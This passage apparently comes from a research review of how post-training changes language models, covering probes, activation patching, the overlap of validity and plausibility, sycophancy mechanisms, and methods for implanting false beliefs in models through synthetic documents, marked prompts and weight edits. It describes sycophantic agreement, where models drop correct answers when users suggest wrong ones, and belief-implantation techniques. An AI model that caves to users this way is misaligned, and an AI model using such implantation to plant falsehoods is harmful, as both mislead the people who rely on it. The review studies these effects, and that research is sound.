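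| Model | Probe, base | Probe, tuned | Answers, base | Answers, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 4.34 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.31 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

The probes separated true from false statements perfectly in every base model. But the base version of Apertus tended to give "True" a higher probability for false statements than for true ones. Instruction tuning corrected the answers in four models, although the probes' accuracy could not improve further. The scores for the base Gemma models are less reliable because those models put most of their probability on words other than "True" and "False".

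Laubrock also fitted a probe on simple statements without "not" and applied it to the negated statements in the same model. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, the probe ranked them backwards, with scores of −1.28 and −1.43. It apparently tracked whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the negation. Training on text prediction could easily produce this heuristic, since a city's name usually appears near the name of its country. After supervised tuning, a probe fitted the same way ranked the negated statements correctly, though only weakly in OLMo 2 (0.69, against 3.05 in Apertus). Laubrock did not test whether the base models' answers to individual statements followed the heuristic, so its role in their errors is an inference.

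Tuning had the opposite effect on judgments of authorship. Laubrock tested each of the six models on chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries. With identical prompts, the tuned version did worse in 14 of the 18 comparisons, and d′ fell by 0.34 on average. But the result depended a good deal on the prompt's wording, and only eight comparisons showed a decline with all three prompts Laubrock tried.

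The probes changed much more at some positions than at others. When Laubrock fitted them on the tokens of the text itself, they transferred between the base and tuned models with an average loss of at most 0.15 at any depth. Many probes had the maximum score on the newspaper articles and textbook summaries, which could have hidden a change. But scores on the chat messages had room to fall, and the largest loss there was 0.16.

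At the last position of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, transferring a probe from the base model to the tuned model lowered its score by 0.7 to 1.9 on average in the upper third of the network. New probes fitted to the tuned models could still recover the information there, but in four of the six families they scored lower than the base model's probes on at least one set of texts. In Gemma 3 4B, the new probe's score on textbook summaries was 0.90 lower. Tuning had rearranged the information at this position and, in some models, made it less accessible.

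### Swapping activations between two models

Activation patching tests whether a difference in activations causes a difference in answers. A base model and its tuned version have the same architecture, so researchers can copy activations from one (the donor) into the other (the recipient). They run the donor on a prompt and store its activations at a chosen layer, then run the recipient and replace its activations at some positions with the stored ones. If the recipient now answers like the donor, the activations at those positions account for the difference between the two models' answers.

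Du and colleagues first swapped activations within a single model. They gave it a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding one from "The city of Paris is in France". If a replacement moved the answer towards TRUE, they counted its location as storing the relevant knowledge. In the Llama models, the maps of these locations correlated at 0.98 or above between the base and Instruct versions. This agreement covers only the most influential locations, because the researchers set the lower half of the scale to zero before comparing the maps.

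Du and colleagues then took the activations for the true statement from the other model. Patching from the base model into the tuned one almost always worked, but patching in the reverse direction often failed. The paper's main text gives no success rates, so it is hard to tell how large the asymmetry is. They conclude that the tuned model can still use the base model's representations of facts but has also developed new ones, which the base model cannot always use.

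Laubrock gave both models the same prompt and swapped activations between them at whole groups of positions, to separate the effect of the text from that of the question that follows it. The table shows d′ for Apertus in judging the authorship of textbook summaries, with activations swapped at layer 16 of 32. The tuned version had gone through supervised tuning only.

| Activations exchanged | Base model receives tuned activations | Tuned model receives base activations |
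|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | −0.04 |
| Text | 0.43 | −0.11 |
| Question and answer cue | −0.42 | 0.41 |

Swapping the text made almost no difference, but swapping what came after it restored the tuned model's ability and more than removed the base model's. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern, although its base version started close to chance.

By layer 16, however, the positions after the text already contain information from it, so the swap shows where the difference between the models lies at that depth, but not where it arose. When Laubrock repeated the swap at other layers, the text activations carried roughly a quarter to two thirds of the difference in the lower layers of Apertus, but none at any layer of OLMo 2.

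Laubrock also built hybrids with the lower layers of one model and the upper layers of the other. Apertus scored 0.59 with its first eight layers from the base version and the rest from the tuned version, and −0.50 with the reverse combination. Tuning evidently changed more than the last step before the answer. But neither hybrid scored between the two original models, so we can't treat the hybrids as simple mixtures of them.

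The negated statements show a larger change in how a model encodes the text. In OLMo 2, transferring only the statement's activations at layer 12 from the tuned model to the base model gave 82% of the improvement, even though all the layers above were the base model's own. The figure was still 75% when the question came after the statement, so the encoding of the statement could not have depended on the question. Tuning had changed the encoding of negation itself, and the base model's upper layers could use the new encoding without any training. In Apertus, transferring the statement's activations gave at most 23% of the improvement, while transferring the activations at later positions gave 96% by layer 10.

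A difference in method may explain the apparent conflict between the OLMo 2 result and the failures that Du and colleagues found when patching from tuned to base models. Du and colleagues replaced one activation at a time, while Laubrock replaced all those belonging to a statement. A representation spread across several tokens could transfer intact when all the activations are replaced but not when only one is.

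### Teaching a model to read what it already encodes

Laubrock also looked for a cause in the tuning data. OLMo 2's 939,344 tuning conversations include 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement is true, but a keyword search found none to judge whether an AI wrote a text. These counts fit the direction of both changes but don't show which examples caused them.

Laubrock tuned the base version of OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 judgments of whether an AI had written a news text. With correct labels, the model reached a d′ of 2.18 on a separate set of newspaper articles and 1.39 on textbook summaries. With random labels, both scores were close to zero. Probes trained on either the original or the tuned model, at the positions of the text being judged, worked almost as well on the other model.

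On the chat messages, training with correct labels had the opposite effect, giving a score of −0.58. A probe fitted to news in the original base model also ranked the chats backwards, because the features that mark AI-written news don't mark AI-written chat in the same way. Across individual messages, this probe's scores correlated at 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, but only at 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels. Classifiers that used only words or short strings of letters from the same news texts predicted the answers less well, with correlations of 0.32 and 0.43. The models trained on correct labels apparently learned to base their answers on something the base model already encoded, even where it led to wrong answers.

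This is good evidence that a pretrained representation can persist and become the basis for new behaviour. However, Laubrock used LoRA, which may favour reusing old representations over building new ones, and the experiment did not reproduce the decline that followed OLMo 2's original tuning. The small number of examples needed suggests transfer, but Laubrock did not measure how quickly the model learns an equally difficult property that the base model doesn't encode, so we can't tell how much the old representation helped.

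### Where validity and plausibility overlap

Poddar and colleagues' belief-bias scores showed that a conclusion's plausibility affects how some tuned models judge an argument's logical validity, which depends only on the argument's form. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked for an explanation in the activations of ten instruction-tuned models from the Qwen-2.5, Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 families.

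Using 1,280 syllogisms, they measured the effect of plausibility separately for valid and invalid arguments, then took the average:

CE = ½[(A(valid, plausible) − A(valid, implausible)) + (A(invalid, implausible) − A(invalid, plausible))]

where A is accuracy. A model that rejects every argument scores zero, so this measure avoids the distortion in Poddar and colleagues' raw gaps. When Qwen2.5-32B answered without writing out its reasoning, it got 100% of valid arguments right if the conclusion was plausible and 60.9% if it wasn't. For invalid arguments, it got 98.0% right with implausible conclusions and 67.5% with plausible ones. The two differences are 39.1 and 30.5 points, which gives a content effect of 0.348.

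Bertolazzi and colleagues found a validity direction by taking the average activation when a model was about to answer "valid" and subtracting the average when it was about to answer "invalid". They found a plausibility direction in the same way, from judgments of whether single statements were true or false. They calculated the cosine similarity of the two directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In the two main models, the similarity was between 0.48 and 0.64 in the layers where steering worked well. The validity direction's similarity to directions for two unrelated distinctions, harmful versus harmless and broader versus narrower terms, was between −0.17 and 0.13.

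In the steering test, adding or subtracting the plausibility direction while a model judged arguments reversed many of its verdicts on validity. Doing the same with the validity direction reversed many judgments of truth. Nearly every model had at least one layer where steering with the other task's direction changed more than three quarters of the answers.

The overlap may partly reflect general approval. "Valid" and "true" both express approval of what the model has just read, while neither control distinction involves approval. A better control would be to ask the model whether sums were correct. If the direction for "correct" overlapped just as strongly with the direction for "valid", the overlap would have little to do with plausibility.

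The method also partly mixes the two concepts, because Bertolazzi and colleagues grouped the arguments by the model's answers rather than the correct ones. Qwen2.5-32B labelled about a third of the invalid arguments with plausible conclusions as valid, but only 2% of those with implausible conclusions. Its "valid" group therefore contained too many plausible conclusions, which would push the validity direction towards plausibility. This could help explain why models with more similar validity and plausibility directions also showed stronger content effects. In a regression on 57 model-prompt combinations, a 0.1 increase in cosine similarity was associated with an increase of about 0.056 in the content effect.

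This mixing can't explain all the overlap, however. When Qwen2.5-32B wrote out its reasoning, its content effect fell to 0.096, so its groups were much less mixed. Yet across all the models, the two directions were about as similar with written reasoning as without it. Written reasoning therefore reduced the errors without separating the concepts at the point of answering.

Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried to separate validity from plausibility. They averaged a model's activations over all the validity questions, subtracted its average over all the plausibility questions, and added 1.5 times the difference to its activations while it judged arguments. In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, but accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model made almost as many mistakes as before, but those mistakes depended much less on plausibility. For Qwen3-14B, the paper reports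 that accuracy rose from 86.5% to 96.7%, but it gives the same 96.7% for the model's accuracy with written reasoning, so the figure may be a mistake. The researchers chose the layer for each model by looking at the results, so the method would probably be somewhat less effective on new arguments.

The study includes no base models, so it doesn't show when the overlap arose. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect it comes from the training data, since most valid arguments that people write down also have true premises. Measuring the same directions in the base versions would test whether it arose in pretraining. The overlap also suggests a form of interference, in which training a model to accept valid arguments with false conclusions might make it more likely to accept false statements. Bertolazzi and colleagues trained no models, so they did not test this prediction.

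### Backup components and sycophantic agreement

When researchers disable an important part of a network, other parts often seem to take over its work. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that these backup components were active all along. In four instruction-tuned models, they found one or two neurons that carried 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right answer to true-or-false questions. Instead of just disabling these neurons, they varied their signal λ from 1 (normal) to −1 (the value for the opposite answer). The contribution of most of the other components they tested followed a straight line, a + γλ. A component with a negative γ reduces the preference for the right answer when the main signal is normal, and reduces it less as that signal weakens. This weaker opposition looks like a backup taking over. They found the same response in the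 base versions of all four models, using between 240 and 535 examples for each, so the opposition arose in pretraining and survived tuning. They studied only one task and selected components whose weights were clearly linked to words for truth or falsehood, so tuning may have changed other mechanisms more.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, studied questions that a model answered correctly until the user suggested a wrong answer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the user's opinion reached the last position of the prompt from about layer 12, before the model began to retrieve its answer at layer 17. A small set of attention heads in the earlier layers carried the opinion, and disabling them removed most of the agreement but hardly affected accuracy on questions without an opinion. Mistral and Gemma models worked similarly, but more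 heads carried the opinion. If the user asked only "Are you sure?", a different set of heads made the original answer less likely. These models were instruction-tuned, so the results alone don't show which stage of training produced the heads. Huang and Cai found that most base models already gave in to disagreement, but that post-training largely determined which answers they abandoned. The heads that carry an opinion could therefore date from pretraining, and tuning could change how strongly they affect each answer. Patching the same heads in the base versions would test this.

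### A new readout or new representations?

Post-training may mostly change the readout, or how a model turns what it already encodes into an answer. This would explain why probes for truth transfer so well, why Laubrock's probes changed little at the positions of the text, and why the answers about negated statements could improve so much when the base models already encoded the truth. It also fits Ward and colleagues' finding that a direction from a base model produced backtracking only in the tuned version. In the toy networks of Jain and colleagues, the wrapper was a particularly simple change of readout.

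But a new readout alone doesn't explain why the tuned model's encoding of a negated statement improved the base OLMo 2 model's answers. It also doesn't easily explain why the refusal direction transferred poorly, or the failures Du and colleagues saw when they patched from tuned models into base models. These results suggest that post-training also builds new representations or alters existing ones, sometimes well before the model forms its answer.

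Some of the disagreement is about terminology, because the activations at the last position both represent the text and help produce the answer. Researchers who probe the last position will find that tuning changed the model's representations, while those who probe the text's tokens will find the representations mostly intact and attribute the change to the readout.

Instruction tuning may have to add less when a concept was already useful for predicting text. Encoding which statements are true helps a model predict encyclopaedia articles, so tuning can use that encoding. Encoding when an assistant should refuse a request helps less with prediction, and the base model's refusal direction transferred poorly to the tuned model. Negation is an intermediate case, since all six base models encoded the truth of negated statements but only two consistently used it in their answers.

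Under either explanation, an old heuristic could survive alongside the new behaviour. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, the direction fitted to simple statements reflected whether a city and a country belong together. Laubrock fitted a new probe after tuning and found a better direction, but this does not show what happened to the old one. Applying the base model's original probe to the tuned model's activations would help settle whether the heuristic survived. If the probe still ranked negated statements backwards, the association would have survived even in a model that now answers correctly.

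## Teaching a model claims that contradict what it learned

Researchers can take a model pretrained on many correct accounts of gravity and train it on thousands of false ones. How much training the model needs to learn the false account, and how well it retains it afterwards, are evidence about whether existing knowledge hinders new learning. If the model later returns to the correct account, that knowledge survived the new training.

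In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to teach models 24 false claims of varying plausibility. They measured belief depth, the extent to which a model treats an implanted claim like something it learned in pretraining.

### Synthetic document finetuning

For each claim, Slocum and colleagues started with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. A language model then proposed kinds of documents that might exist in that world, such as textbooks and news articles, and wrote and revised such documents. They trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens long, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts. They used LoRA and the next-token loss of pretraining, so the model received the claim in much the same form as its original knowledge. The web texts and a fixed marker at the start of each synthetic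 document made the model less likely to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

The claims fall into four categories:

| Category | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data, which ends earlier |
| Before cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join the LIV tour in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
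| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

Slocum and colleagues also tried two methods that take less compute. For the first, another model wrote 20 system prompts asserting the claim as convincingly as possible, and they used the best one. The second was AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights to replace one stored association with another.

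### Using a claim and defending it

One egregious claim was that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether the model applied this claim more generally, Slocum and colleagues asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures in commercial bakeries, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. A second model judged whether each answer fit the false claim or the true one, and the researchers discarded ambiguous answers.

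Models trained on the documents used most implanted claims consistently in practical tasks, but were less consistent with the egregious ones. They also gave the false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English. Prompted models did well on these tests too, but AlphaEdit often changed one consequence of a claim without changing the rest.

Models that were only prompted with the false claims gave them up when challenged. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. A model trained on documents saying that Kansas voters approved an anti-abortion amendment in 2022 still said that it passed by 52% to 48%. A model that had only read the claim in its prompt correctly answered that voters rejected the amendment. The trained models also maintained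 most of their false claims through a four-turn debate with another model, often inventing arguments for them. The exceptions were again mainly egregious claims.

The trained models abandoned the false claims much more often when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. This is weak evidence that their old knowledge persisted, because search results also swayed the original model. When Slocum and colleagues gave it results supporting the false claims, for most kinds of claim it adopted the falsehood about as readily as the trained models adopted the truth.

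### Two laws of gravity in one model

It takes little work to see how much an inverse cube law would disturb. For a planet in a circular orbit of radius r and period T, the acceleration is proportional to r/T². If gravity weakens as 1/rⁿ, then

r/T² ∝ 1/rⁿ, so T² ∝ rⁿ⁺¹

Saturn is about 9.6 times as far from the Sun as Earth. Under the inverse square law of gravity, its year lasts about 30 Earth years (9.6^1.5), which matches observation. Under an inverse cube law, if Earth's year stayed the same, Saturn's would last about 92 (9.6²). A model that properly learned the false law would have to revise the orbit of every planet or learn why the orbits stayed the same. Slocum and colleagues used long descriptions partly to settle such questions.

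After training, the model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, and the law also affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers showed it a text stating the law and asked what was false, it could identify the law as the error.

The request reveals that the text contains a mistake, but this can't be the whole explanation, because models given the same request usually failed to find the mistake when the implanted claim was more plausible. Asking the gravity model what was false in a correct text about the inverse square law would show how much the hint contributed. If it rejected the correct law just as readily, its success on the false text would be little evidence that it had retained the correct law.

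If the result holds up, training on 40,000 documents that contradicted the correct law confined it to some contexts without erasing it, and the type of question determined which law the model used. Nobody retrained the model on correct physics to see how quickly it recovered.

### Why implausible claims are harder to teach

Before training, Slocum and colleagues measured the probability the model gave to the false option in two-choice questions about each claim. Across the 24 claims, this probability predicted how well training would work, with an r² near 0.6 on most tests. The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, were a poorer predictor.

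Implausible claims also needed more documents. The model typically began to favour a false claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. By 10,000 documents, the subtle and before-cutoff claims scored highly on direct questions, while scores for the egregious claims kept rising up to 40,000.

The toy model of supervised tuning predicts a delay of this kind, because an answer with a lower starting probability takes longer to learn. It doesn't predict that variety matters, because repeating an example in the toy model works as well as showing a new one. But when Slocum and colleagues cut the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000 and kept the number of training steps the same, the language model's belief in one egregious claim fell from 80% to 50%. The claim was that programmers routinely skip code marked with an "ignore below" comment. The same cut hardly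 affected belief in the more plausible claims. Perhaps the model can memorise a small set of documents without changing its answers elsewhere, which would matter more for a claim that starts with little support.

These results don't show that contradiction itself is the cause. Egregious claims also differ from recent events in subject and in how many other facts they affect. The after-cutoff claims come closest to a control that contradicts nothing, but the model had little to learn from many of them. The researchers chose surprising real events and implanted versions in which those events never happened, so the original model often already favoured the false version.

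Prior knowledge also affected how the model responded to warnings. Slocum and colleagues added a notice to every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. The notice weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on other claims, even though the model could easily recognise the documents as false when asked. They had more success with training conversations in which a system prompt told the model that the claims were false and that it must pretend otherwise. Once they removed the prompt, the model no longer gave the false answers it had practised.

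### More time to think

Longer reasoning made o1 less dependent on familiar wording, so it might also help a model recover correct knowledge. Slocum and colleagues tested this by implanting six claims in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model. Two claims were egregious, two were subtle and two were before-cutoff. They told the model to look for contradictions with other facts, and varied the length of its reasoning in four ways, from asking for up to 30 steps to forcing an exact number of reasoning tokens.

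None of the four methods consistently reduced the false answers. The model switched between the true and false answers during its reasoning in at most about 10% of cases. In one example, it mentioned that recipes commonly recommend 350°F for cakes but settled on 450°F. A model that starts from a false premise may simply draw conclusions from it, unlike a model decoding a cipher.

The test stopped at about 1,200 reasoning tokens because the model mostly repeated itself beyond that point. Slocum and colleagues suggest that models get little practice in current training at questioning what they firmly believe. A model trained to check its premises might do better with the same amount of reasoning.

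### Probing for the old belief

To test internal representations, Slocum and colleagues trained truth probes on 200 true and false statements about ordinary subjects and applied them to the implanted claims. They counted an implant as successful only if the probes classified the false claim as true and the correct one as false. Most claims passed, but the most egregious did not.

But claims the model had only read in its system prompt also passed this test. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so the correct knowledge must still have been there. Passing therefore shows which claim the model currently represents as true, but not that training erased an old belief.

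The researchers then ran a stricter test on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, after implanting 20 false and 20 true claims in it at once. They trained new probes to separate true statements from false ones, including the implanted claims, and tested each probe on a subject left out of its training. If a single direction in the activations marked implanted falsehoods in general, these probes should have detected it.

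They detected most of the false claims, but only two of the five before-cutoff claims and none of the after-cutoff ones. By this measure, more plausible falsehoods more closely resembled genuine knowledge.

Slocum and colleagues caution that a detectable difference does not necessarily mean the model disbelieves the implanted claims. When they examined what one of these probes was responding to, they found features associated with false statements, but also with hypothetical scenarios and with things being normal or conventional. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text did, which may have affected the activations. Including true implanted claims controls for some effects of synthetic text, but documents defending an absurd claim may well contain more of these words than documents reporting a true one. Counting words that express surprise in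 each category would help determine whether the probes detected falsehood or writing style.

### False facts that the weights never learned

Synthetic document finetuning needs a new training run for every set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, instead trained one model, Qwen3-8B, to treat any claim in a marked part of its prompt as its own knowledge. The training data covered up to about 10,000 false facts, and each document came after the fact it assumed. The loss covered only the document, so the model learned to write as though the marked fact were true.

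They tested the model on facts it had never seen in training. An answer counted towards the belief rate only if it followed the false fact and neither the answer nor the model's written reasoning mentioned the prompt as the source. On simple questions, the rate rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. Much of the original model's low score came from answers that named the prompt as the source, not from answers that rejected the claim.

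The new behaviour was weaker than behaviour from ordinary document training when a user pushed back or asked a question that assumed the truth. Facts about events after the model's training cutoff were the easiest to implant through documents but among the hardest to implant this way. The model had no knowledge of those events, so it tended to attribute them to the prompt. Evidently, a model can fail to adopt a claim even when the claim doesn't contradict what it learned.

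Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs that the trained model still represented the facts as false. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle of the network into the words they make more likely at the output, to measure how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. These words were prominent when the original model processed a false fact. In the trained model, they appeared no more strongly for false facts in the marked part of the prompt than for true facts.

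This is another reason not to treat a missing falsity signal as evidence that the correct information was erased. The training included no documents about the test facts, so the model presumably still had the correct information in its weights. The training had changed how the model used its prompt. Sutradhar and Roger also tried reinforcement learning that penalised any mention of the prompt as a source. This raised the belief rate further, but they warn that rewarding a model for doing well on a measure of belief makes that measure harder to trust.

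Their comparison also revealed a side effect of ordinary document training. They asked models whether various entities were real or fictional, including Hogwarts and some they had made up. Models trained on documents about a single false fact lost much of their ability to distinguish real entities from fictional ones, while the model trained to use marked facts kept most of it. Scores on three general benchmarks hardly changed for either kind of model, so standard tests would not have detected the damage. The loss could have come from the falsehood or from training on so many documents about one subject. Separating these explanations would require training on documents about an unfamiliar but true fact.

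### Damage to unrelated facts

*In Praise of Stubbornness* reports that contradictory updates did much more damage to a model's earlier knowledge than updates compatible with what it knew. After GPT-2 small learned 1,000 new facts that contradicted nothing it knew, it still answered about 93% of the 2,000 earlier facts correctly. Accuracy rose above 98% when the updates were restricted to neurons that earlier training had used little. This restriction did not protect the earlier facts from contradictory updates, and as few as 10 to 100 such updates could push accuracy below 60%. The larger GPT-2 XL and GPT-J models also lost unrelated facts.

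The two conditions also differed in how much training came before them. The researchers introduced the compatible facts after one round of training and the contradictory ones after two, because the model first had to learn the facts that they would later contradict. A third round of new, compatible facts would have been a better control.

With full finetuning, contradictory facts also took twice as many epochs (passes through the data) to learn. This measures hindrance directly, but low starting probability might explain it, because training a model thoroughly on one answer makes every alternative very improbable. In the toy model, an answer that starts at a probability of one in ten takes about 13.3 units of training to reach 90%, and one that starts at one in five million takes about 26.6. Comparing contradictory and compatible answers with the same starting probability would show whether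 any additional delay remained.

Work on newer models suggests that contradicting pretrained knowledge need not do such broad damage. In *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates*, Nguyen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) replaced facts in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3-4B. Ordinary LoRA training on each of three sets of facts lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by at most 1.3 percentage points. MEMIT, which edits weights directly, lowered them by 8.6 to 16.6 points.

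MMLU could miss losses like the confusion about real and fictional entities. The GPT-2 experiments also tracked facts that the models had just learned in finetuning, which may be more fragile than knowledge acquired throughout pretraining. But the difference between LoRA and MEMIT shows that damage depends heavily on how researchers change a model, even when they teach it the same facts.

### When old answers return

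Nguyen and colleagues also counted how often the models gave the old answer instead of the new one. Their methods reached 97% to 98% accuracy on the wordings used in training, so they tested the models on paraphrases. The table gives the results for Qwen-3-4B after LoRA training. The last column is calculated on the assumption that no response counted as both new and old.

| Set of facts | New answer | Old answer | Neither |
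|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 25.3% | 9.8% | 64.9% |
| ZsRE | 69.0% | 6.8% | 24.2% |
| MQuAKE | 47.5% | 3.6% | 49.0% |

The model returned to the old answer in only a small part of its failures. On CounterFact, it gave a third answer more than six times as often as the old one. Most failures therefore look like fragile new learning rather than competition from pretraining. The figures may understate competition somewhat, because Nguyen and colleagues assume the original model knew the old answers, and it couldn't return to any it didn't know.

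A replaced answer can also reappear after further training. Nguyen and colleagues took the models that had learned the CounterFact updates and trained them on MQuAKE, a different set of facts. Old answers that had seemed gone returned in 11.5% of cases in Llama and 17.1% in Qwen.

They explain this with the margin between the two answers:

m = log p(new answer) − log p(old answer)

Successful training leaves a positive margin γ. If later training changes the weights by a small amount Δ, the new margin is at least

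γ + ∇m · Δ − (κ/2)‖Δ‖²

where ∇m is the gradient of the margin and κ is a limit on how sharply the margin curves near the current weights. The old answer can't overtake the new one while this expression is positive. It is most likely to return if the original margin was small, if later training happens to push against it, or if the surrounding landscape is steeply curved.

Ordinary finetuning rewards the new answer without specifically penalising the old one, so the new answer can end up only slightly more probable than the old. Nguyen and colleagues found that the old answer could remain quite probable even as the model learned the new one. They therefore added a preference loss that favours the new answer over the old, and trained the model to keep its loss low even when they slightly disturbed its weights. This lowered the rate at which the model later returned to the old answer to 3.7%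 for Llama and 7.7% for Qwen.

The return of the old answers is good evidence that they had been suppressed, since the later training set was not meant to teach them again. Some might still be lucky guesses, especially when a question has few plausible answers, as with a person's native language. Counting how often the models gave other answers of the same type would indicate how many old answers to expect by chance.

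### From false claims to true ones

The false law in the gravity experiment, an inverse cube law, conflicts with a large body of correct knowledge, including the length of Saturn's year. The trained model may have been using that knowledge appropriately when it identified the law as an error. The same knowledge should support a true law, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would also resist a true law that contradicted its intuitions.

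For example, Venus takes longer to rotate once than to orbit the Sun. This sounds wrong to anyone who expects a day to be shorter than a year, but it follows from two figures that a model has probably read, about 243 Earth days for the rotation and 225 for the orbit. A model with that expectation would have to change one default belief but could keep both figures. Checking the claim more carefully would give it more reason to accept it.

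Slocum and colleagues' comparisons of training documents suggest that this kind of support matters. Documents taught a claim better when they stated it clearly and agreed with the description of the false world. Attributing the claim to more credible people and institutions made no clear difference. Greater variety among the documents hardly affected the model's answers to direct questions but greatly improved its use of the claim in related problems. The researchers had to invent a network of supporting evidence for each falsehood, much of which would already exist for a true claim.

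However, existing knowledge doesn't always help. A heuristic can be wrong in a particular case and still agree with nearly everything else the model has read. For example, associating a city with its country usually works, but it fails in negated statements. Knowing the individual facts would not necessarily stop the model from using the heuristic.

Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 true claims, but only as a control for their probes, so those claims don't show whether true claims are easier to learn. To find out, researchers could teach a model true and false claims to which it initially gives equally low probability, using the same number and variety of documents for both. If only starting probability matters, the model should learn both at the same rate and keep asserting both equally often when asked to find errors in them. If it learned the true claims faster, or kept asserting them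 more often, then experiments with false claims would overestimate how much pretraining hinders the learning of true ones.

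## Learning concepts and rules related to ones already learned

Most new concepts resemble one the model has already learned in some ways and differ from it in others, as a physicist's concept of force does with the everyday one. The resemblance can make the new concept faster to learn, or it can make the two hard to distinguish. Which effect occurs depends largely on how much the network's representations of the two concepts overlap and whether both concepts require the same output.

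### How one update affects two items

Suppose a network represents items A and B as vectors a and b, each of length 1, and scores an item by taking the dot product of its vector with a weight vector w. A's score is s = w·a. If its target is t and the loss is ½(t − s)², one gradient step with learning rate η changes the weights by

Δw = η(t − s)a

This changes A's score by η(t − s), because a·a = 1. It also changes B's score by η(t − s)(a·b), although the step didn't involve B. Because a and b have length 1, a·b is the cosine of the angle between them, so the change in B's score is the change in A's score times that cosine.

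Let both scores start at 0, with a target of 1 for A and a learning rate of 0.5. One step on A raises its score to 0.5 and has these effects on B:

| Cosine | B's new score | B's error if its target is 1 | B's error if its target is −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.05 |

B's error was 1 before the step. With a cosine of 0.9, training on A moves B almost halfway to its target if the targets agree, and almost as far in the wrong direction if they conflict. With a cosine of 0.1, B hardly moves.

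Overlap also affects how quickly the network learns both items together. With very small steps, the errors shrink at a rate of 1 + ρ if the targets agree and 1 − ρ if they are opposite, where ρ is the cosine. When ρ is 0.9, reducing both errors to a tenth takes 1.2 units of training if the targets agree and 23 if they are opposite. When ρ is 0.1, it takes 2.1 units if they agree and 2.6 if they are opposite.

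The earlier toy model of tuning had only one question, so contradiction slowed learning only by giving the correct answer a low starting probability. With two overlapping items, conflict itself slows learning, but only because the network has to get both right. The errors still fall to zero unless a and b are identical, so conflict doesn't lower the final accuracy. Real networks can also change their representations, and may learn to make a and b overlap less.

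### Three explanations of forgetting

Teaching a model new facts can make it fail questions it used to answer correctly. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 facts it didn't know and 8,000 it knew well. The model's accuracy on other facts it knew well rose to 93% as it learned the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the unknown facts. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

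The researchers considered three explanations. Training on unfamiliar questions might teach a model to answer even when it doesn't know the answer. New facts might use up limited storage and displace old ones. Or the updates for new facts might disturb old facts with similar representations.

To compare these explanations, they invented places and assigned each to a country. Some places had names that combined parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers. The model learned all the invented facts in every condition. Learning a million facts about places with combined names lowered accuracy on real facts by 39 points, but learning a million about places with random identifiers lowered it by at most 4. A habit of guessing or a lack of storage should have lowered accuracy by similar amounts in both cases.

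The evidence against the storage explanation is limited, because the model probably had plenty of unused capacity. Choosing one of about 200 countries takes about 8 bits, so the answers to a million questions amount to roughly one megabyte, in a network with 1.5 billion parameters. The model also needs additional storage to tell the places apart, but the experiment still can't show what happens when a network runs out of space.

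A further test varied the overlap more gradually by replacing one or two tokens in each invented name with pieces of random identifiers. The similarity scores come from the model before fine-tuning, and the model learned 10,000 facts in each condition:

| Invented places | Average cosine similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
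| Names with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Names made from real tokens | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

This is strong evidence that overlap matters. But the names that resembled cities in the model's representations also resembled them in spelling, so the experiment doesn't separate overlap in meaning from overlap in wording.

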